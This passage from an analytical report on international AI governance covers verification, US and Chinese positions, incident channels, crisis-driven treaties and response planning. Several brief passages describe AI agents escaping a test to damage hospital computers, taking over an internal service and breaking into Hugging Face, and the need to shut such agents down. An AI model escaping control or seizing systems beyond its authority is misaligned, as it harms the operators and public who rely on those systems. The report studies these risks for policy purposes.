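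The weakest-link and competition premises are harder to combine than advocates suggest. On Hirshleifer's island, a resident whose neighbours have all built high walls has good reason to finish the last stretch, because a gap would flood the resident's own house. Residents mainly need reassurance that the others will build. Cooperation is harder in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps. Advocates of strong enforcement therefore need to show that AI is more like a prisoner's dilemma than like Hirshleifer's island.

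### Whether others could check an agreement

An agreement deters cheating only if the likely punishment outweighs the gain. Let G be what a country gains by cheating, L what it loses if others catch it, and q the chance that they do. Cheating does not pay if

q × L > G.

If cheating would bring in $200 billion and the penalty is $500 billion, others must have more than a 40 per cent chance of detecting it to deter it. They must also detect it before the cheater's new model is finished. Somebody then has to impose the penalty, which would be difficult if the cheater were the United States or China.

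Compliance with an international agreement is much easier to verify when violations leave traces, as they do under the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a banned gas were rising. Air samples taken in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China without anyone having to enter a factory there, and emissions then fell. A very large data centre is also hard to hide because it needs a great deal of power and cooling, but its electricity use does not show whether the model inside is safe.

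Amodei compares the proposed outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would examine how a company trains its models, check whether it keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. This could work well where a company and its government both welcome it, but a government secretly building a military model would be unlikely to give a rival's inspectors the same access.

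Most governments are not ready to do this work even within their own borders. The November 2026 World Internet Conference report found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were weaker at technical evaluation and checking compliance than at setting up institutions. The report does not cover military AI.

### The American objection

The US government has been the most prominent opponent of a global system. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. He repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control",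 according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces this position to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In the plan, the administration criticised many international efforts for promoting "burdensome regulations" and values at odds with American ones, and for being increasingly influenced by China. It preferred to shape global standards by exporting American technology.

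Parts of this objection are reasonable. Treaties take years to negotiate, and one written around the chatbots of 2023 would probably have been little use for governing the agents of 2026. Governments that use AI to watch their own citizens would help write any global rules. A slow or badly designed system could delay useful medicines without restraining the most secretive military programmes.

But the objection is to central control, which most forms of coordination do not involve. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied that regulation would stay with sovereign countries, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. Axios (2025) pointed out that if the United States refuses to take part, it might be outside any global agreement on how to handle an AI disaster. The agreement would then lack the country where many of the leading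 developers work.

### Common rules and shared blind spots

International rules might make AI systems more alike, and so more likely to fail together. Suppose three countries test new models in different ways, and each test misses 10 per cent of dangerous faults. If the misses are independent and the countries share their results, only 0.1 per cent of faults get past all three. If the countries replace their tests with one common test of the same quality, 10 per cent get through. Real tests would miss some of the same faults, so keeping three would help less than this.

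Countries should share test results but keep using different tests. They can also agree on an outcome and let each operator choose how to achieve it. For example, a rule could require hospitals to keep treating emergency patients through a week without AI, and leave them free to use paper records, a second supplier or extra staff.

Even if countries avoided common rules, their AI systems could still become less varied. If the American export policy succeeded, hospitals and utilities in many countries would run on the same few American models.

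### The charge of self-interest

Companies that warn about AI may gain from the rules they propose. Limits on the speed of progress, for example, could make it harder for other companies to catch up. When Amodei published the September essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race and questioned whether the industry should police itself.

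Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, similarly argued that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not use it as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with China. The state-backed Chinese newspaper Global Times was much harsher, calling Anthropic's essay a "Cold War playbook" that was really meant to hold back Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

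Critics can point to Amodei's promise in the essay that developers would have time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A Chinese official could fairly ask why China should sign an agreement designed to keep it in second place.

An interested party's warning can still be true, and other participants have interests too. China would gain if the United States slowed down or stopped restricting its chip exports, and the 2025 World Internet Conference report criticises such restrictions. Companies that are behind gain from having no limits. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both endorsed Amodei's proposal. Their support is evidence against the idea that it favours only Anthropic, but is consistent with the suspicion that it favours large American companies as a group.

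It is more useful to judge each measure by how much it would burden the company proposing it. Outside evaluators with lasting access could embarrass Anthropic and slow it down, so its commitment to them is some evidence of sincerity. An industry-wide speed limit would constrain the leading company much less. Giving the decision to a public body would address Karpf's worry better than relying on any company's good intentions. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, likewise called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

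### Securitisation

Political scientists call the process of turning an issue into a matter of survival "securitisation". Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with authority declares that something people value faces a threat to its existence. If the audience accepts this, the government can take exceptional measures it could not otherwise justify. For example, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

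The theory is about who declares a threat, what they want to protect and which measures the declaration makes possible, not whether the threat is real. With AI, different answers can support opposite policies. People who see AI as a danger to humanity have a reason to accept limits that apply to everyone, while people who see Chinese AI as a danger to the West have a reason to support export controls and a faster race.

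Amodei's essay makes both appeals. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter to the Singapore newspaper The Straits Times, calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei used words such as "authoritarian" and "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of adversaries made the public less willing to cooperate with them against common threats. Its writer, a freelance policy adviser, accepts that the study was about the public and not the leaders who would negotiate. This is thin evidence, but the reaction of Global Times is consistent with it.

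A threat can be both real and politically useful, so securitisation does not refute the case for coordination. It is, however, a reason to subject any emergency powers over AI to time limits and independent review. Otherwise a government could keep those powers long after the danger had passed, or use them against critics and companies it disliked.

### From shared warnings to a world regulator

The measures that people call international coordination need very different amounts of support.

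| Measure | What must be true, besides that harm crosses borders |
|---|---|
| Shared warnings and incident reports | Early news of a failure helps others limit it |
| Joint safety testing | Countries can compare results without giving away secrets |
| A pause or speed limit | The main rivals take part, they can check one another, and the extra time makes AI safer |
| A world regulator | National authorities working together would do worse, and governments would obey the regulator |

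Shared warnings are useful even to countries that distrust one another, because they let other countries act before a malicious program has spread far. Acting on a warning does not require a country to stop any research. Companies may hide incidents to avoid embarrassment or to keep a flaw secret, so governments would need to require reports and protect sensitive details. The World Internet Conference found particularly clear gaps in incident reporting, emergency response and joint exercises across borders.

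The case for a pause depends on all five premises and on a judgement about the harm a pause would do. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. Delay would also postpone AI's benefits. If medical uses of AI would save 500,000 lives a year, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost only if it cut the chance of a disaster that killed 800 million people by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Two people who agree on every premise about competition and borders will therefore reach opposite conclusions if one thinks the risk is tiny and the other thinks it is 5 per cent.

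The argument would need much more support to justify a world regulator. A central body could make a mistake that affected every country, and the most powerful states might control it or ignore it. In a statement for The Elders, a group of former leaders, Robinson has called for "binding, globally agreed regulations". But binding rules do not require a world regulator. In civil aviation, countries agree on common safety standards through a UN agency, and each country's authority enforces them.

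## What governments have agreed, and whether more must wait for a crisis

By December 2026, governments had set up several ways to discuss AI risks but had agreed on almost nothing that would stop a failure already spreading between countries. An international arrangement could prevent the first failure in a cascade, warn others, cut the links along which the failure spreads, or help people recover. Existing arrangements mostly concern prevention and warning.

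### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region and published its first report on 1 July 2026. Its work informs the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This forum for all countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Kawamori's *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, said before the meeting that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

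Neither body can make a company test a model or switch one off. They can give governments without an AI laboratory the same evidence as governments with several, which may lead to better national rules. But they work far too slowly to warn anyone about a fault that spreads within hours.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. At a Beijing summit in May 2026, they agreed to resume talks (Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*), and they had met by late September (Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After a summit in Washington that month, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two armed forces will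 conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". But it was unclear which incidents would justify using the AI channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The channel could be most useful when one country mistakes an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and damage computers at a Chinese hospital. American officials call to say it was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack might say the same. Let a be the chance that Chinese officials gave to an accident before the call, and c the chance that a guilty government could offer an equally convincing explanation. If an innocent government can always offer one, the chance of an accident after the call is

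a / (a + (1 − a) × c).

If a is 50 per cent and anyone could make the claim, so that c is 1, the call leaves the chance at 50 per cent. If the Americans also hand over computer records that a guilty government could fake only one time in ten, the chance rises to 91 per cent. The channel therefore needs engineers who can exchange and check evidence, as well as diplomats.

A call between governments during a crisis also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

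In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start unless a human is involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

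The agreement, as Bessent described it, also leaves gaps. An officer who approves an AI system's list of targets in a few seconds would still count as "involved". The agreement also does not cover the advice behind a decision to attack, and neither did the earlier promises about nuclear weapons.

### Paris and Bridgetown

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. They could still receive alerts informally, but they have not promised to send any.

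On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that connecting AI to nuclear command systems was "a recipe for catastrophe" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

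The United States has rejected central control of AI by international bodies. In September, American technology executives signed an agreement at a meeting with President Trump, but it focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

| Arrangement | What it could do to a cascade | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Help prevent failures by giving governments common evidence | Power over companies and states |
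| US–China dialogue and channel | Warn, and settle whether an incident was an attack | An agreed list of incidents to report |
| US–China understanding on human control | Help prevent a war that AI starts | An explanation of how it would work, and a way to check it |
| Paris Call | Help prevent failures through testing, and warn through alerts | The two leading AI powers, and deadlines |
| Guterres's proposed framework | Help prevent failures and warn, if countries adopt it | An agreed text |

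None of these would cut off a faulty model or restore a hospital's computers. Companies and national authorities would have to do that, mostly under rules written for other emergencies. Participants in Bridgetown called for stronger institutions to respond to AI risks, particularly in poorer countries. Such institutions could help with recovery if they are funded.

### The argument that a crisis has to come first

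*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, argues that rapid progress towards binding international rules may become possible only after an AI crisis. They think the main countries and companies currently have too little reason to agree. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty. China will not let outsiders inspect confidential models. Smaller countries want access to AI and investment more than strict rules. Regulators also have far less money than the companies they oversee. Britain's AI safety institute began with £100 million for two years, while one industry estimate put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion.

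A visible disaster could make inaction look worse to governments than cooperation. Political scientists call such a shock a "focusing event". It attracts attention and lets leaders overcome opposition that would normally block them, but only until the public and politicians move on to something else.

The channel between Washington and Beijing came six months after the paper, without a worldwide disaster. But it sets no binding limits on AI, and the thesis allows for limited cooperation in narrow areas, so the channel does not refute it.

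### Four earlier crises

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not tell other countries until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the explosion, countries adopted two binding conventions, one on reporting accidents to other countries and one on helping them respond. They could move quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already existed and its experts had written guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Countries did not adopt a broader convention on reactor safety until 1994. It relies on them to review one another's reports and has no penalties.

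**The 2007–08 financial crisis.** Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 and the Financial Stability Forum all existed before the crisis. Afterwards the forum became the Financial Stability Board, which now warns about AI, and the Basel III agreement required banks to hold more capital. Wilkinson and colleagues say these reforms succeeded partly because every major economy suffered at once and officials understood how the panic spread. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the new rules. Regulators did not finish Basel III until December 2017, and a few months later the US Congress loosened the post-crisis rules for mid-sized banks, including Silicon Valley Bank.

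In May 2017 the WannaCry program locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment. It disrupted hospitals across England until a security researcher stopped it by registering a web address. Britain had opened its National Cyber Security Centre the year before, and Microsoft had published a fix in March. Britain then centralised its response to cyber crises, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act or a prepared procedure.

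Wilkinson and colleagues credit WannaCry with clarifying that states should not attack services such as health care. They acknowledge in a footnote that UN experts had already agreed on norms for cyberspace in 2015. In June 2017, a month after WannaCry, the next UN expert group broke up without agreement. That same month, NotPetya exploited the Windows flaw that WannaCry had used.

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) already existed and countries had a legal duty to report dangerous outbreaks. But the WHO could not enforce cooperation, governments competed for vaccines, and arguments over the origin of the virus turned into arguments over blame. Countries adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Wilkinson and colleagues say the agreement's guidance on critical matters, such as fair access to vaccines and long-term funding, is either missing or non-binding.

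### Which AI crises would lead to rules

COVID-19 killed millions of people in every part of the world but did not produce good international rules, so severity alone is not enough. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is more likely to produce lasting rules if the harm is undeniable, it affects all the major powers, the public trusts the relevant experts, and an institution already exists to coordinate the response.

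These conditions are plausible, but the researchers drew them from the same few cases that the conditions are meant to explain. A better test would be to use them to predict the results of future crises. A failure at an American AI provider would hurt the United States and its allies much more than China, which mainly uses its own models, so it should lead to few global rules. The October attack on French refrigerators should also lead to few, since it hit one region and France blamed a hostile state. A practical way to break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography would threaten almost every country at once, and organisations that set cryptographic standards already exist, so it should be one of the more likely causes of a lasting agreement.

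### Preparing the response

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have draft agreements ready before a crisis. Countries would settle the main duties and wording, leave the hardest questions for later, and divide the text into parts so they could adopt only those that fitted the emergency. The model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on HFCs, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. An American-led draft had been ready for years before enough countries supported it.

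Crossing an agreed red line would start the response. For example, evidence that someone was using AI to design a biological weapon could oblige governments to notify one another. National AI safety institutes, which now mostly test models and do research, would gain a formal role in emergencies. Governments could also prepare powers to demand data from companies or temporarily restrict a system, with defined triggers and court oversight. Hotlines would connect political leaders, and teams from allied countries' institutes would help diagnose what had gone wrong.

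The paper also asks developers to build in ways to shut models down. A shutdown would stop an agent that was still breaking into computers, but it could start a second emergency if hospitals or utilities depended on the same model. Something similar happened during WannaCry, when some English hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because they had not received central advice early enough. A shutdown procedure therefore needs a list of essential users and a way to keep their services running.

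### The coordination gap

Leading AI companies have safety policies that set out which test results would lead the company to add safeguards or hold back a model. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that these policies concentrate on preventing harm but neglect how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. Each company pays for its own preparations, while much of the benefit goes to others, so companies prepare too little.

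Mengesha takes three models from other fields:

- **Health.** Under the International Health Regulations, a government has to notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event might be an international emergency.
- **Nuclear safety.** The IAEA's scale rates nuclear events from 0 to 7, so officials do not have to argue about what "serious" means during an accident.
- **Infrastructure.** In the United States, a designated federal agency leads on each critical sector and brings its operators together to share information.

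The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how much depends on what people have to report. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and made it public the next day, so a 24-hour deadline starting from that discovery would have changed almost nothing. But OpenAI's staff had found on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service. A 24-hour rule that also covered near misses would have required a report by 6 July, five days before the break-in began. Other companies might then have checked their systems, although nobody yet knew which company the agents would enter.

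Mengesha proposes a registry of planned responses. A public authority would describe possible emergencies, and AI companies, cloud providers, utilities and government agencies would each file what they would do and when. Suppose a cloud provider plans to shut down a data centre if an AI agent escapes there, while a hospital plans to switch to a backup model in the same data centre. Each plan looks sensible alone, so the authority would see the conflict only by comparing them.

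Companies might file impressive plans they could not carry out, so Mengesha suggests testing the plans in exercises and requiring companies to put up money they would lose if they failed to act as promised. The registry could start in one country, or between two governments that already trust each other. It would not need worldwide agreement, which Mengesha considers unrealistic for now.

### Agreements that came before a disaster

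Countries have sometimes agreed on binding rules before anyone was hurt. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there, and a 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them widely. Countries gave up little by accepting these bans, because the weapons were not yet important to them. AI already earns companies billions of dollars and matters to armies, so countries would give up much more by limiting its progress.

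The closest precedent for preventing a software failure is the year 2000 problem. Many older programs stored years as two digits and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Officials from more than 120 countries met at the UN in December 1998, and a centre funded through the World Bank opened two months later to help them share information about repairs. The date passed with only minor failures, though experts still disagree about how much of the repair work was necessary. Countries had a known deadline and nothing to gain by leaving their computers broken, whereas AI has no such deadline and its developers gain by moving faster than their rivals.

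A near miss can also lead governments to coordinate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. Coordination therefore doesn't always have to wait for a disaster, but the precedents suggest that governments find it hard to agree on burdensome limits without at least a serious scare.

### Whether a crisis would leave time to act

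Negotiations that start after a fast-spreading failure can help only with the next one. The Chernobyl conventions took five months, which is very fast for a treaty, but the North American blackout of 2003 spread in minutes, and CrowdStrike's faulty file did its damage in little more than an hour.

Waiting for a crisis is therefore a gamble that the first one will be small enough to learn from. Let w be the yearly chance of a crisis that frightens governments into acting, and d the yearly chance of a global catastrophe. If at most one of them can happen in any year, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is

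d / (w + d).

If the yearly chance of a smaller warning disaster (w) is 5 per cent and the yearly chance of a global catastrophe (d) is 0.5 per cent, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is about 9 per cent. Smaller disasters are usually more common than larger ones, so a warning will probably come first. But governments would wait about 18 years on average for the first of the two events, and a warning helps only if they respond well to it.

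### Whether preparation leads to better rules

Rules made in a hurry can be unjust. In October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, the UN added the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi to its list of people suspected of financing terrorism. Governments froze his assets without showing him the evidence or giving him a hearing. The EU's highest court ruled in 2008 that the European measures had violated his rights, and the UN removed him from its list in 2012. After an AI disaster, governments might similarly ban a company or a whole type of model before anyone had established the cause.

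Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises do not reliably produce good rules, but argue that a crisis often produces some rules and that their quality depends heavily on earlier preparation. They call their approach "explicitly second-best" and would prefer countries to agree before anything goes wrong. Mengesha is more impatient and argues that no one should choose waiting for a disaster as a strategy. Still, the two papers recommend much of the same work now.

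A text prepared before a crisis can speed up agreement afterwards, as the IAEA's guidelines did when they helped countries write the Chernobyl conventions within months. But it also favours whoever wrote it. If American companies and a few rich governments draft the emergency rules for AI, other countries may have to accept them under pressure, as poorer countries did after 2008. Drafting the text openly and giving emergency measures an expiry date would reduce that danger.

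COVID-19 is harder to reconcile with the reply. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second for ability to handle an epidemic. Both then had more COVID-19 deaths per person than most other rich countries. They had laboratories and written plans, but their leaders hesitated or ignored the advice. The exercises that both papers recommend would work best if the actual decision-makers took part. American and Chinese officials could begin with a mock incident on their new channel, which would quickly show whether they agreed on when to call.
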